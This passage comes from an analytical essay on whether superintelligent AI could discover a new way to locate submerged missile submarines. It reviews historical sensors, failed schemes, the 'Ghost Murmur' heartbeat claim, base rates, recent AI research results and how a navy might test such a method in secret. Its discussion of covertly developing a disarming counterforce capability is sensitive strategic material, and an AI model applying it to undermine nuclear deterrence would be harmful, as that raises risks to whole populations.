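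If the sound spread evenly in all directions, that gain would multiply the range by about 32. In the deep channel the sound spreads mostly sideways, so its power falls only in proportion to distance, and the same gain multiplies the range by up to 1,000 until absorption becomes the main limit. Neither the gain nor the channel would have been decisive alone. The first array went onto the seabed off the Bahamas in 1952, and SOSUS tracked noisy Soviet submarines in the Atlantic until the Soviet Union built quieter ones.

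Buff cited active sonar, magnetic anomaly detection and SOSUS as evidence that breakthroughs in finding submarines keep happening. Only SOSUS meets the definition used here. By 1937 the British Admiralty believed that sonar had largely solved the submarine problem, but in 1940 German submarines attacked on the surface at night, where sonar could hardly detect them. Rand dates the key instrument for magnetic detection, the fluxgate magnetometer, to 1936. It senses a magnetic field through the field's effect on an iron core inside a coil. In 1944 American flying boats used magnetic detection to help sink three German submarines in the Strait of Gibraltar, where submarines had to pass close to the aircraft. In the open ocean it could only confirm a contact made by another sensor.

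A sensor based on sound physics can still fail, even with a great deal of money behind it. Over-the-horizon radar detects targets far beyond the curve of the Earth by bouncing its signal off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Some of these radars still work. But in 1973 the United States and Britain closed Cobra Mist, a very large one on the English coast, after about two years because noise swamped its signals. Investigators never established where the noise came from.

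Infrared and camera satellites changed nuclear strategy in opposite ways. Infrared satellites protect a second strike by warning of an attack, while cameras exposed silos and bases. Rand writes that the first American camera satellites, flown under the Corona programme from 1960 to 1972, exceeded their modest goals. She attributes this partly to the programme's narrow aims and its use of technology that already existed or nearly did. Within a few years, the cameras revealed a good deal that Soviet planners had hidden behind closed borders.

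### Searches that failed or stayed in dispute

Successes are easier to remember than failures, so a fair count has to include the methods that people expected to work.

| Search | Period | What it would have needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic "remote viewing" | 1972–1995 | A new law | Nothing usable |
| Joseph Weber's crystal neutrino detector | 1980s | An unexploited effect | Theorists ruled it out |
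| Finding submarine wakes by radar | 1978 onwards | An unexploited effect | In dispute |
| Following submarine wakes with sensors on the hull | 1980s or earlier | An unexploited effect | Perhaps works at close quarters |
| High-frequency gravitational waves | 2000s | An unexploited effect | Rejected in 2008 |
| Quantum radar | 2008 onwards | A new instrument | Small gain in the laboratory |
| "Ghost Murmur" heartbeat sensor | 2026 | A new instrument | Almost certainly false as described |

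The dispute over wakes began with images from Seasat, an American satellite that carried an imaging radar over the oceans for a little over three months in 1978. *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, a technical report, says the images showed features of the seabed, which scientists had thought radar could not reveal. Ship wakes also appeared as a much narrower V than the standard theory predicted. The results made people doubt whether radar oceanographers understood what their instrument was measuring. They also suggested that radar might be able to show a submarine, since it could show an underwater sandbank.

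Researchers later explained Seasat's seabed images with ordinary physics. Tidal currents speed up over shallow ground and change the small ripples on the surface, which the radar detects. Known laws had produced an effect that experts did not predict, and it took an instrument in orbit to reveal it. No one has publicly shown that this led to a way to find missile submarines. A slow submarine far below the surface affects much less water than a sandbank, which stays in place and affects kilometres of it.

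The Soviet Union also tried to follow wakes from underwater. Its attack submarines carried SOKS, a system of sensors that sampled the water for changes left by another boat. IBTimes UK, citing newly declassified files, reported that a Soviet submarine had used SOKS to follow an American one for six days without being noticed. Western navies had paid little attention to the method because they thought it ineffective.

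That report deserves some weight, although one account of one chase says nothing about how often the system failed. It also concerns trailing, which is easier than searching. A boat has to cross a wake to sense it. On a straight course of length ℓ through an area A that contains a trail of length L, the average number of crossings is

2ℓL / πA

The trail in the earlier example lasts a day and is 220 kilometres long. A hunter searching 10 million square kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour would cross it about once every 300 days, and would sense it only at the right depth. SOKS could help a captain keep following a submarine, but the captain would usually have to find it by other means first.

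Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) quotes a CIA report from the early 1970s, which found that Soviet anti-submarine capabilities "fall far short of the minimum requirements". The report also mentioned circumstantial evidence that some Soviet aircraft carried an infrared wake detector, but the CIA has blacked out several pages of that section, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

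Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that pass through rock and seawater almost unhindered. Promoters proposed using high-frequency gravitational waves for a kind of radar that nothing could block. JASON, the group of scientists that had earlier examined Weber's neutrino claims, studied the idea for the American intelligence community. *JASON Study Debunks Gravitational Wave “Threat”* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that the group found no credible foreign threat from the use of such waves for communication, propulsion or detecting objects.

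A rough calculation agrees with JASON. A magnetic field turns a tiny share of the microwaves that cross it into gravitational waves of the same frequency. For a field of strength B and length L, that share is about

4πG B²L² / (μ₀c⁴)

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. A field of 10 tesla, several times stronger than a hospital scanner's, extending over 10 metres converts about 8 parts in 10³⁴. A billion-watt microwave beam would therefore produce one quantum of gravitational wave roughly every eight seconds. A receiver of the same kind would have the same minute chance of turning each one back into something measurable. It would register one event in about 10³⁴ seconds, or more than 10 million billion times the age of the universe, even if every wave reached it. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, but those came from colliding black holes and had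 far lower frequencies.

Quantum radar has a sounder basis but offers a smaller gain. The transmitter makes pairs of linked photons, sends one of each pair towards the target and keeps the other to compare with what returns. Theorists showed in 2008 that this could match the performance of an ordinary radar with four times the signal, if the signal was very faint and the background bright. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a fourfold gain extends the range by only about 40%, which an ordinary radar could match by transmitting four times the power. In 2016 a Chinese state company claimed a quantum radar with a range of 100 kilometres, but published laboratory tests with microwaves have worked at around a metre. No version would penetrate seawater better than ordinary radar.

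Remote viewing is the only search on the list that would have needed new laws of physics. Rand recounts how, for about 25 years, American agencies paid psychics to describe distant places. Their tasks included telling nuclear targets from non-nuclear ones and describing sites that other methods could not reach. The CIA began the work in the early 1970s, partly because it had learned of similar Soviet research. In 1975 it asked a psychic to describe a secret site at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet nuclear test range. He avoided several important questions and gave many wrong answers, and the official who assessed the trial suggested running the tapes through a lie-detection test. The work continued until 1995, when an outside review found no usable result.

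Its supporters argued that it was cheap, an enemy could not detect it and nobody knew of a defence against it. The same arguments would apply to any hypothetical sensor, including one a superintelligence might discover, because they concern only how valuable success would be, not how likely it is.

### Ghost Murmur

In April 2026 Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter, and one of its two crew members hid in a mountain crevice for nearly 48 hours until rescuers reached him. The New York Post reported, from unnamed sources, that the CIA had found him with a device called Ghost Murmur, which supposedly used quantum magnetometers to pick up his heartbeat from far away and AI to separate it from background noise. Adevărul's *Dispozitivul CIA care ar fi localizat pilotul căzut în Iran*, a Romanian news report, gives the claimed range as about 64 kilometres. It adds that President Trump appeared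 to confirm the story when a reporter asked about it, saying nobody had ever heard of such equipment.

*What Is Ghost Murmur?*, a Newsweek story in the Miami Herald, said that Newsweek could not verify the report. It also said the airman had a locator beacon, which American aircrews have used since 2009, and had come out of hiding to use it. The beacon would explain the rescue without any new sensor.

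In Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University, who has measured the heart's magnetic field since the 1970s, said the field is barely detectable 10 centimetres from its source and a thousand times weaker at a metre. Chad Orzel of Union College said the signal a kilometre away would be about a trillionth of its strength near the chest, and pointed out that sheep, dogs and jackrabbits have heartbeats too. He suspected the story was a joke at a reporter's expense, or disinformation meant to convince an enemy that the device existed.

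Mail.ru's *Ученые усомнились в существовании устройства ЦРУ «Призрачный шепот»* carried two further replies. Thad Walker of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that detecting a heartbeat from even 100 metres would be astounding, and that the best magnetometers he knew of would need several days to do it. Dmitry Budker said magnetometers can detect soldiers with rifles in shallow tunnels, but that finding the airman would have required a magnetic object other than his heart.

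Walker's estimate is easy to check. The heart's magnetic field is roughly 0.1 nanotesla at 10 centimetres and weakens with the cube of distance, so at 100 metres it is a billion times weaker. That is about 1,000 times below what the best laboratory sensors can detect in one second. Sensitivity improves with the square root of measuring time, so a sensor would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to detect the heartbeat. At one kilometre it would need more than 30,000 years. At 64 kilometres the heartbeat would be some 250 billion times too faint to detect in one second.

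A sensor that could find a heartbeat 64 kilometres away could also locate every missile submarine in the world. A missile submarine's hull is about two trillion times as strong a magnet as a human heart, so by the cube law the sensor could detect an untreated hull from about 800,000 kilometres, twice as far as the Moon. News reports around the world covered the story as a rescue, and none of them drew that conclusion.

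Meanwhile, real instruments are improving. War on the Rocks' *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, which also rejects the heartbeat story, describes a sensor array at a working mine that tracked a screwdriver through 20 metres of rock and a mining vehicle 152 metres away. Those ranges are typical for quantum magnetometers detecting small objects.

### A rate per decade

Four of the seven successful methods were decisive. Over about 11 decades, that is 0.36 per decade, or one every 28 years. With only four events, this rate is very uncertain. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.9 per decade.

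Only one of the four, SOSUS, could find submerged submarines, so the rate for them is about 0.09 per decade, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.5.

| Target | Decisive methods since 1915 | Rate per decade | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything of military importance | 4 | 0.36 (0.1 to 0.9) | 30% (9% to 61%) |
| Submerged submarines | 1 | 0.09 (0.002 to 0.5) | 9% (0.2% to 40%) |

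The rates depend as much on what counts as a breakthrough as on the statistics. Counting centimetre-wave radar, synthetic aperture radar and moving-target radar separately would raise the rate in the top row. The rate in the bottom row would fall to zero if SOSUS were considered a better kind of listening and therefore not new.

To apply these figures to a superintelligence, we have to guess how many decades of ordinary research its work would equal. Suppose it did 50 years' worth. At 0.09 decisive methods per decade, it would have a 36% chance of finding at least one against submarines, with an interval of 1% to 92%. That range is too wide to settle the question, but it does make both near-certainty and near-impossibility hard to justify from history alone. The estimate also assumes that the superintelligence would have the equivalent of the sea trials and new equipment that real researchers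 had, which faster thinking does not provide.

### Why the count may mislead

This count leaves out successful methods that are still secret. The US Navy did not openly acknowledge what SOSUS was for until 1991, 39 years after the first array. The government declassified Corona in 1995, 35 years after its first successful flight. If half of all decisive methods stay officially secret for that long, the public record is incomplete from about 1990 onwards. Counting only up to 1990 raises the rate for submarines from 0.09 to about 0.13 per decade, which is well within the existing uncertainty.

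Methods also stay officially secret after rivals have learned about them. The Soviet Union knew about American camera satellites within a few years and learned a great deal about SOSUS from spies long before 1991. A method that could locate a rival's whole submarine force today might be harder to keep from that rival than from the public. But a rival that found out about the method would have its own reasons to keep quiet.

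Failures disappear from the record more easily than successes because nobody writes the history of an effect that a laboratory tried for six months and dropped. Remote viewing is well documented mainly because it lasted so long and the CIA released its files. Rand contrasts it with Corona, where secrecy kept expectations modest while engineers worked. With remote viewing, secrecy kept independent scientists from stopping a programme that the CIA's own tests had already discredited. The missing failures do not change the rate per decade, but they mean that any promising idea is much less likely to succeed than the two tables suggest when read side by side.

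Researchers probably found the easy effects early. All four decisive methods were in use by about 1970, and none has appeared in the public record since. If the rate of discovery had been constant, the chance of all four falling in the first half of the period would be about 6%. This suggests a decline but doesn't establish one, particularly because the dividing point was chosen after seeing the dates. But the number of physicists and the money spent on sensors have grown enormously since 1970, so the rate of discovery for a given amount of effort has fallen by more than the dates alone indicate.

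There is a physical reason to expect this. Every decisive method has used sound in the sea, or light or radio through air and space, because those signals travel far there. All other signals fade quickly, are hard to detect, or stay in the water near the submarine. If the remaining effects yield decisive methods a tenth as often, the 36% chance from 50 years of research falls to about 4%.

### Old laws and new uses

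None of the seven successes came from a new physical law, and the one serious attempt to use unknown physics failed for 25 years. This fits the limits argument, but the count adds little to it, because seeing none in 11 decades rules out only rates above about 0.27 per decade, or one every 37 years, at 95% confidence. A much stronger reason to doubt a new law is that its effects would have to appear in a submarine but not in any laboratory.

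Five of the seven did come from unexploited effects, some of which physicists had understood for half a century or more. On this point the record supports the discovery argument. The laws of radio were already known in 1930, for example, but within five years they had led to an unexpected advance in air defence, radar.

Someone had proposed or tried the basic idea behind each of the seven successes at least eight years before its first military use. They do not look like the kind of method often imagined in the discovery argument, one that is missing from every expert's list. Hülsmeyer had his radar patent. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson patented underwater echo-ranging in 1912, weeks after the Titanic sank. Britain used loops of cable on the seabed to detect the magnetism of submarines in the First World War, long before anyone flew a magnetometer. Inadequate equipment usually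 held these ideas back, and sometimes the lack of a buyer did.

Forerunners are easier to spot in hindsight. In 1919 the German physicist Hugo Lichte worked out how temperature and pressure bend sound in the sea, and deduced that it would travel unusually far in deep water. Few people noticed the paper, and Ewing and Worzel demonstrated the effect 25 years later. A superintelligence that had read every paper and followed up every consequence could plausibly have seen its importance by the early 1920s. To get from there to SOSUS, it would still have needed to know how loud submarines were at low frequencies and how noisy the deep ocean was, and nobody had measured either yet.

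## Whether a new detection effect could be found and proven out of sight

Measuring the noise of submarines and of the deep ocean required sending ships to sea, which takes time and may attract a rival's attention. Navies, oceanographers and satellites have been measuring the sea for decades, so a superintelligence today would start with far more data and could get further by reasoning alone. How much further depends on the stage of the work.

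### From an idea to a working system

| Stage | What reasoning can do | What someone has to measure | What a rival might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Nearly everything | Nothing new | Nothing |
| Simulation | Work out what known laws imply | The sea's layers, currents and noise | Nothing |
| Reanalysis of existing data | Design and run the search | Nothing new, if the records contain the trace | Nothing |
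| Laboratory test | Design the test, and sometimes make it unnecessary | How a real sensor or scale model behaves | Very little |
| Sea or field trial | Choose the most informative trials | How strong the trace is, and how often nature imitates it | Ships and aircraft on what may look like an ordinary exercise |
| Deployment | Design the system and plan production | Whether the sensors keep working in large numbers | Factories, satellite launches, ships laying sensors |

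Simulation could save a lot of time, but turbulence limits it. The amount of fine detail in a flow depends on its Reynolds number, UL/ν, where U is the speed, L the length of the object and ν the viscosity of the water. For a 171-metre submarine at five knots, it is about 350 million. By a rough textbook rule, the number of grid points needed to compute every swirl is the Reynolds number to the power 9/4, or about 10¹⁹ here. The largest turbulence simulations have used about 3.5 × 10¹³. Engineers therefore replace the smallest swirls with approximations, which they adjust until the results match measurements. A superintelligence might invent better approximations, but it would need measurements to confirm that they were better.

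A simulation also models only the processes its makers include. It can show unforeseen consequences of those processes, which is how a superintelligence might discover an unexploited effect. But if the trace depends on something the simulation omits, such as how plankton react to a passing hull, more computing power will not reveal it.

Engineers can settle some questions in a laboratory, such as how much noise a sensor itself produces, which they can measure in a shielded room. Submarine wakes are harder to test, because a 1/100-scale model towed through a tank at the submarine's speed has only a hundredth of its Reynolds number. The tank also has no weather or marine life.

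Faster thinking can't always speed up trials at sea. Background noise in the South China Sea changes so much with the seasons that a discoverer without earlier records would need about a year to learn how often a new sensor raises false alarms there.

### What AI had done in science by late 2026

Four recent results needed very different amounts of new measurement. The one that needed the least was a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased AI model, that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. They cover 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific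 American as reporting that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

If most of these proofs are right, AI can already do difficult research in subjects that require only reasoning. But mathematicians have not finished checking them. The independent panel OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

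In detection research, the closest equivalent is working out what known laws imply, as Wilkins did when he calculated that an aircraft would reflect radio waves. A computer could check that such a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether an assumption about the sea is true, such as how often internal waves look like a submarine's trail.

AI has also designed instruments. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues used software to search for unfamiliar arrangements of optical parts that would outperform gravitational-wave detectors designed by human experts. These detectors compare laser beams to measure tiny distortions of space. The work is good evidence that AI can find a new instrument for a known signature.

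Physicists could test these designs in simulation instead of building them because they know very precisely how lasers and mirrors behave and had already measured the noise in working detectors. Nobody has built a full-size detector from any of these designs. A superintelligence could design a submarine sensor in the same way, but much of the noise would come from the sea, which physicists understand far less well than the inside of an interferometer.

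*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) offers a closer parallel to an unexploited effect. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it. The researchers recorded how the particles moved in a laboratory and trained a neural network to infer the forces between them. The inferred forces contradicted some common assumptions about the particles' electric charge, although the underlying laws of electromagnetism were already known. The work depended on new measurements from experiments that two of the researchers carried out.

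*Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) starts from simulated data. Such data can show that a method of inferring forces works, and may reveal what the simulated laws imply, but an experiment is still needed to find out whether real particles behave the same way.

### An enzyme system in old data

The fourth result came from a search of existing records, which is also how a superintelligence might find a submarine's trail in satellite images. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how Claude agents searched databases containing 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. The usual software for such searches looks for features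 listed in advance and misses anything else. One agent read the raw DNA and noticed an unusual series of repeats near the gene for a known type of enzyme.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents took 21 hours to narrow some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. An AI could search radar images of the sea, or infrared images like those of Zhang and colleagues, in the same open-ended way.

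But people may have seen the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and that his group had used the 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

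Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' conversations, that the company's biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. A 2021 study had already described the enzyme and a stretch of DNA next to it that codes for no protein, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats in that stretch, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that the three formed one system. Anthropic's chief executive said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

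The source of the data matters more here than the dispute over credit. Other scientists had already collected the DNA and run the 2022 experiment, so Claude could reach its main finding without any new measurement. The case shows that AI can quickly notice something most specialists had missed, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find what specialists could not, since Mestre's group appears to have made the same finding.

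Anthropic's scientists still had to do laboratory work to learn that the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs, molecules that cells make by copying DNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does. A superintelligence that found an odd pattern behind submarines would similarly have a promising lead, but would not know whether the submarines caused the pattern or whether the pattern appeared in other seas.

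Mestre's group apparently had its finding for years without most other biologists knowing, and several teams were working towards similar results from overlapping data. A navy could more easily keep a discovery to itself, because rivals cannot download the tracks of its submarines.

### What an archive could prove

Those tracks would let a navy look for traces far too faint to see in any one image. Suppose that a submarine's trail, even added up along its whole length, is only a tenth as strong as the typical random variation in a radar image. Nobody could pick it out. But the navy knows where its own boats were, so it could cut out the strip of sea behind each boat, line up the strips and average them. Averaging N strips reduces the random variation by a factor of √N. Making the trail stand out at five times the remaining noise would take

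N = (5 / 0.1)² = 2,500 strips

If eight SSBNs were always at sea and satellites had taken one usable image of each every week, the archive would need to cover about six years. A superintelligence could analyse it in days, without any visible activity.

The result would prove that the trail exists, but would not help anyone find an enemy submarine. A searcher who does not know the submarine's path cannot line up the strips, so the trail in each new image would still be only a tenth as strong as the noise. Searching the 100,000 cells in the earlier example takes a signature at least four times as strong as the noise, which is about 40 times the strength of the trail in a single image.

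A superintelligence that tests very many ideas on an archive can also mistake chance patterns for real effects. If it tested a million meaningless patterns and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, about 1,000 would pass. A second test on records it had set aside would leave about one, and a third would probably remove it. Physics would let it reject many patterns before testing them. Still, each round uses up fresh records, so the amount of data limits how many ideas it can check, however quickly it produces them.

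Captains choose where to patrol and how deep to go, often to take advantage of layers that bend sound away from listeners. A pattern that appears wherever submarines are may therefore come from the water their captains prefer, and more data of the same kind would not settle whether it does. To find out, the navy would have to run a sea trial, though a discreet one, by ordering boats into other waters or comparing the same place with and without a boat.

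### What a rival would notice

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if the United States used AI to process intelligence it already collects, the change could be "relatively invisible" to its adversaries, so they might not respond in time. Other states would have longer to react if the ocean were filled with sensors, because they could see that happening. He was talking about very fast AI progress, which he and Lalwani think governments should take seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

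The distinction is sound, but much work falls between those two cases. Navies regularly send submarines, aircraft and survey ships to sea for training, and a test of a new sensor could look much the same. A rival may see equipment without understanding its purpose. The US Navy passed off its SOSUS listening stations as centres for oceanographic research. The public would know about a new group of radar satellites soon after launch, but not about the software used to find submarine trails in their images.

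AI could also remove a common clue to secret research, a sudden gap in published work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. If a superintelligence did the research, no group of well-known scientists would suddenly stop publishing. Fewer people would also know the secret, so there would be fewer to recruit as spies.

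The weakness of the most secret route is that it relies on existing sensors, which were not designed to follow every submarine at once, as a disarming strike would require. Suppose an enemy has five SSBNs at sea, and existing satellites give a current position for each one 20% of the time, independently of the others. All five would be visible together only about one time in 3,000, so a finder who checked once a day would wait more than eight years on average. If extra sensors raised the figure for each boat to 80%, all five would be visible together about one time in three.

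So a state might discover and test a method almost invisibly but still have to build something noticeable before it could rely on the method. It would not have to if its existing coverage were already good enough, for example if it had thousands of satellites, launched for another purpose, whose radar happened to record the right trace. Winter-Levy expects a further delay even after an overnight breakthrough, because armed forces have to test new technology and rewrite their plans around it.

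### Testing on one's own submarines

A navy can test a detection method on its own submarines without telling their crews. The detection team reports where it thinks the submarines are, and after each submarine returns, the navy compares those reports with the submarine's log. The team does not know the submarines' paths in advance, which avoids the main weakness of the archive search.

The number of tests depends on how reliable the method has to be. To be 95% confident that a method finds a submarine at least a fraction p of the time, a navy needs this many successes in a row:

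n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a method has a detection rate of at least 95% would take 59 independent trials without a miss. Showing a rate of at least 99%, roughly the rate needed in the earlier example of ten SSBNs, would take 299 trials without a miss, or 473 with a single miss.

With eight boats at sea and one attempt on each boat every day, a navy could collect 299 results in under six weeks. But attempts against the same boat in the same water tend to succeed or fail together. If the navy counted only one result per patrol, and each patrol lasted two and a half months, collecting 299 would take nearly eight years. The time needed lies somewhere between these two estimates, and a superintelligence could shorten it by choosing the most informative boats, depths and seas.

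Testing is simpler on land, where an army can park or drive a vehicle wherever it likes. The US Air Force's trials with a Scud launcher in 1990 were a fair guide to how hard such launchers would be to find in the Gulf War the next year. To run similar trials today, the United States would have to buy or borrow Russian and Chinese launchers, or build copies, and guess how their crews would hide them.

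### Proving it on an enemy's submarines

Tests on a country's own submarines may not apply to an enemy's, depending on what causes the signature. Every submarine displaces water and most have steel hulls, so engineers can adjust those signatures for size, speed and depth. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a boat with half the magnetic strength would reduce a magnetic sensor's range by only about a fifth. A trace that came from a particular hull coating, propeller or cooling system might not appear at all behind a foreign boat. A cautious finder would therefore prefer an effect it could explain to a pattern it had only observed in its own fleet.

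The enemy's waters differ too. Sea ice covers parts of Russia's northern bastion, and if the US Navy tested its method in the open Pacific, it would not know how often that ice produced false alarms. Winter-Levy said that an attacker preparing to attack a command network has to practise on a model of it, and that such simulations are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real system. Simulations of foreign submarines have the same limitation.

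The hardest thing to measure is how many enemy submarines the method misses. If a screen shows four, there could still be a fifth. But submarines have to return to base, and satellites photograph naval bases, so the finder often has a good idea of how many are out. If the system followed a contact from the day a submarine left until the day satellites photographed that submarine returning, this would be strong evidence that it had tracked the submarine throughout. The finder could repeat the test for years without the other side knowing.

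This is the best way around the problem, but it has limits. Clouds, covered docks and tunnels can hide which boats are in port. A correct total can also be misleading, because three real tracks and one false one give the same count as four real ones. Tests also accumulate slowly. If an enemy SSBN fleet made ten patrols a year, the finder would need about six years to record 59 successes in a row, which would be enough to support only the 95% detection rate.

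The finder could also compare its results with those of attack submarines that were trailing enemy SSBNs by sonar. If they were trailing five boats and the new method had independently found all five, the method's true detection rate could still, with so few cases, be as low as 55% at the same level of confidence. Even that figure is probably too favourable, because the boats that attack submarines trail are likely to be the noisier or less careful ones, which the new method may also find more easily.

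None of these checks covers how the enemy would behave in a war, when it might send more submarines to sea and use tactics it had kept in reserve. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and doubted that the president would simply accept it. If the superintelligence had found an effect that people could understand and measure for themselves, the president's advisers could examine the physics. If it had instead produced a detector that nobody understood, they would have only its test record, mostly from submarines other than the enemy's.

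## How the hiding side responds to a new detection method

A finder who has proved a new detection method still has to build the system and use it before the other side adapts. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast the threatened states adjust. If the advantage comes first, an attack might succeed before those states catch up. This could happen even without a sudden leap in AI, because governments can be slow to respond for political or bureaucratic reasons.

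Suppose the finder needs B years after the discovery to build and test a working system. The hider learns of it after L years and then takes A years to adapt. The window lasts

W = L + A − B

and never opens if W is zero or less. The table gives three invented cases, in years. The first two roughly follow Pimpale's estimates for ocean surveillance and new submarines.

| Case | Finder builds (B) | Hider learns (L) | Hider adapts (A) | Window (W) |
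|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites that the hider notices, and sailing deeper is enough | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| New satellites that the hider notices, but only a new submarine will do | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| New software for existing satellites, which stays secret for five years | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

In the formula, the hiding side adapts either fully or not at all. In practice, it can recover some of its concealment immediately and the rest over many years, as the Soviet Navy did.

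### The Soviet Navy's slow answer

The first Soviet nuclear submarine entered service in 1958. In 1961 SOSUS, the American network of seabed microphones, tracked a US missile submarine across the Atlantic to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, more than 6,000 kilometres away.

Soviet missile submarines had to pass through that gap because their missiles could not reach the United States from home waters. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes how the US Navy exploited this. SOSUS gave attack submarines and patrol aircraft an approximate position to search. An attack submarine then followed the missile submarine, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the missile submarine again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided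 with the Soviet boats they were trailing at least three times.

The Soviet Navy could avoid the gap or make less noise. In 1973 it began to deploy the Delta class, whose missiles eventually had a range of nearly 5,000 miles. These boats could threaten the United States from bastions near home, where Soviet forces could protect them and the water was too shallow for the deep sound channel that SOSUS relied on. Longer range had other advantages, so it is unclear how much of this change was a response to American tracking.

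Quieting Soviet submarines took longer. American planners had predicted it since the early 1960s and expected the Delta boats that went to sea in 1976 to be quieter, but those boats were still loud. The first Soviet submarine whose quietness surprised them was the Victor III, an attack submarine. Soviet missile submarines remained noisier than the best Soviet attack submarines throughout the 1980s.

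| Soviet step | Year | Years after the 1962 detection |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that could reach the United States from home waters | 1973 | 11 |
| First clearly quieter attack submarine, the Victor III | 1978 | 16 |
| Attack submarine about as quiet as its American rivals, the Akula | mid-1980s | more than 20 |

Ignorance explains only part of the Soviet delay in quieting submarines. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, and his spy ring showed Moscow how vulnerable its missile submarines were. The method of quieting them was also known. Robert Morse, the assistant secretary of the Navy for research, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic in the technology" of quieting. Engineers had to examine every machine, mounting and pump.

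Making submarines quieter was difficult. When the new American submarine Gurnard proved surprisingly noisy, engineers found no flaw in the design and traced the noise to many small imperfections in suppliers' parts, which the shipyard had not checked well enough. The Soviet Navy had more trouble enforcing quality control because its shipyards belonged to powerful separate ministries. A hider can therefore know how to counter a threat and still need more than a decade to do it.

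The searching side also kept adapting. Ford and Rosenberg (2005) explain in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* that American naval strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines, to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war. In peacetime, only 10–20% of the Soviet Union's roughly 65 missile submarines (about 7 to 13) were at sea at any time, and American attack submarines could try to detect them as they left port. Long and Green add that the US Navy used ships towing long lines of microphones, laid sensors quickly near the bastions when needed, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

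Outsiders still disagree about how well this would have worked. In 1975, Soviet forces held exercises in projecting power far from home, while their later exercises focused on finding enemy submarines and protecting missile submarines. That change suggests that Moscow took the threat seriously. But in nearly all unclassified studies at the time, analysts doubted that American submarines could find quiet boats in shallow water. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date, and Winter-Levy said the American advantage was never great enough for one to work.

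The physicist Richard Garwin had argued that it was "inconceivable" for a navy to trail a whole fleet covertly for long, because countermeasures were inevitable and would work. Admiral Jeremiah's account of his attack submarines in the 1980s suggests that Garwin was too confident, at least about the Soviet Pacific Fleet. But by then the Akula submarine was appearing, and one participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to track a single boat. Countermeasures eventually worked, but they took about two decades.

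The United States would have more trouble repeating this now. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. He also quotes an American general who in 2021 described Russia's newest attack submarines as "very quiet, nearly on par" with American ones. The Office of Naval Intelligence had judged that Russia's latest missile submarines would be only marginally louder than those. China's missile submarines are probably noisier, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

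The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. In July of that year, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to an official history cited by Long and Green, the goal was to destroy at least 50–75% of the force, which could have left up to half of the launchers to retaliate. The most ambitious part of the programme was a stealthy drone that would follow launchers from high above Soviet territory. The United States cancelled it after the Cold War ended, before it entered service.

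### Responding without knowing the cause

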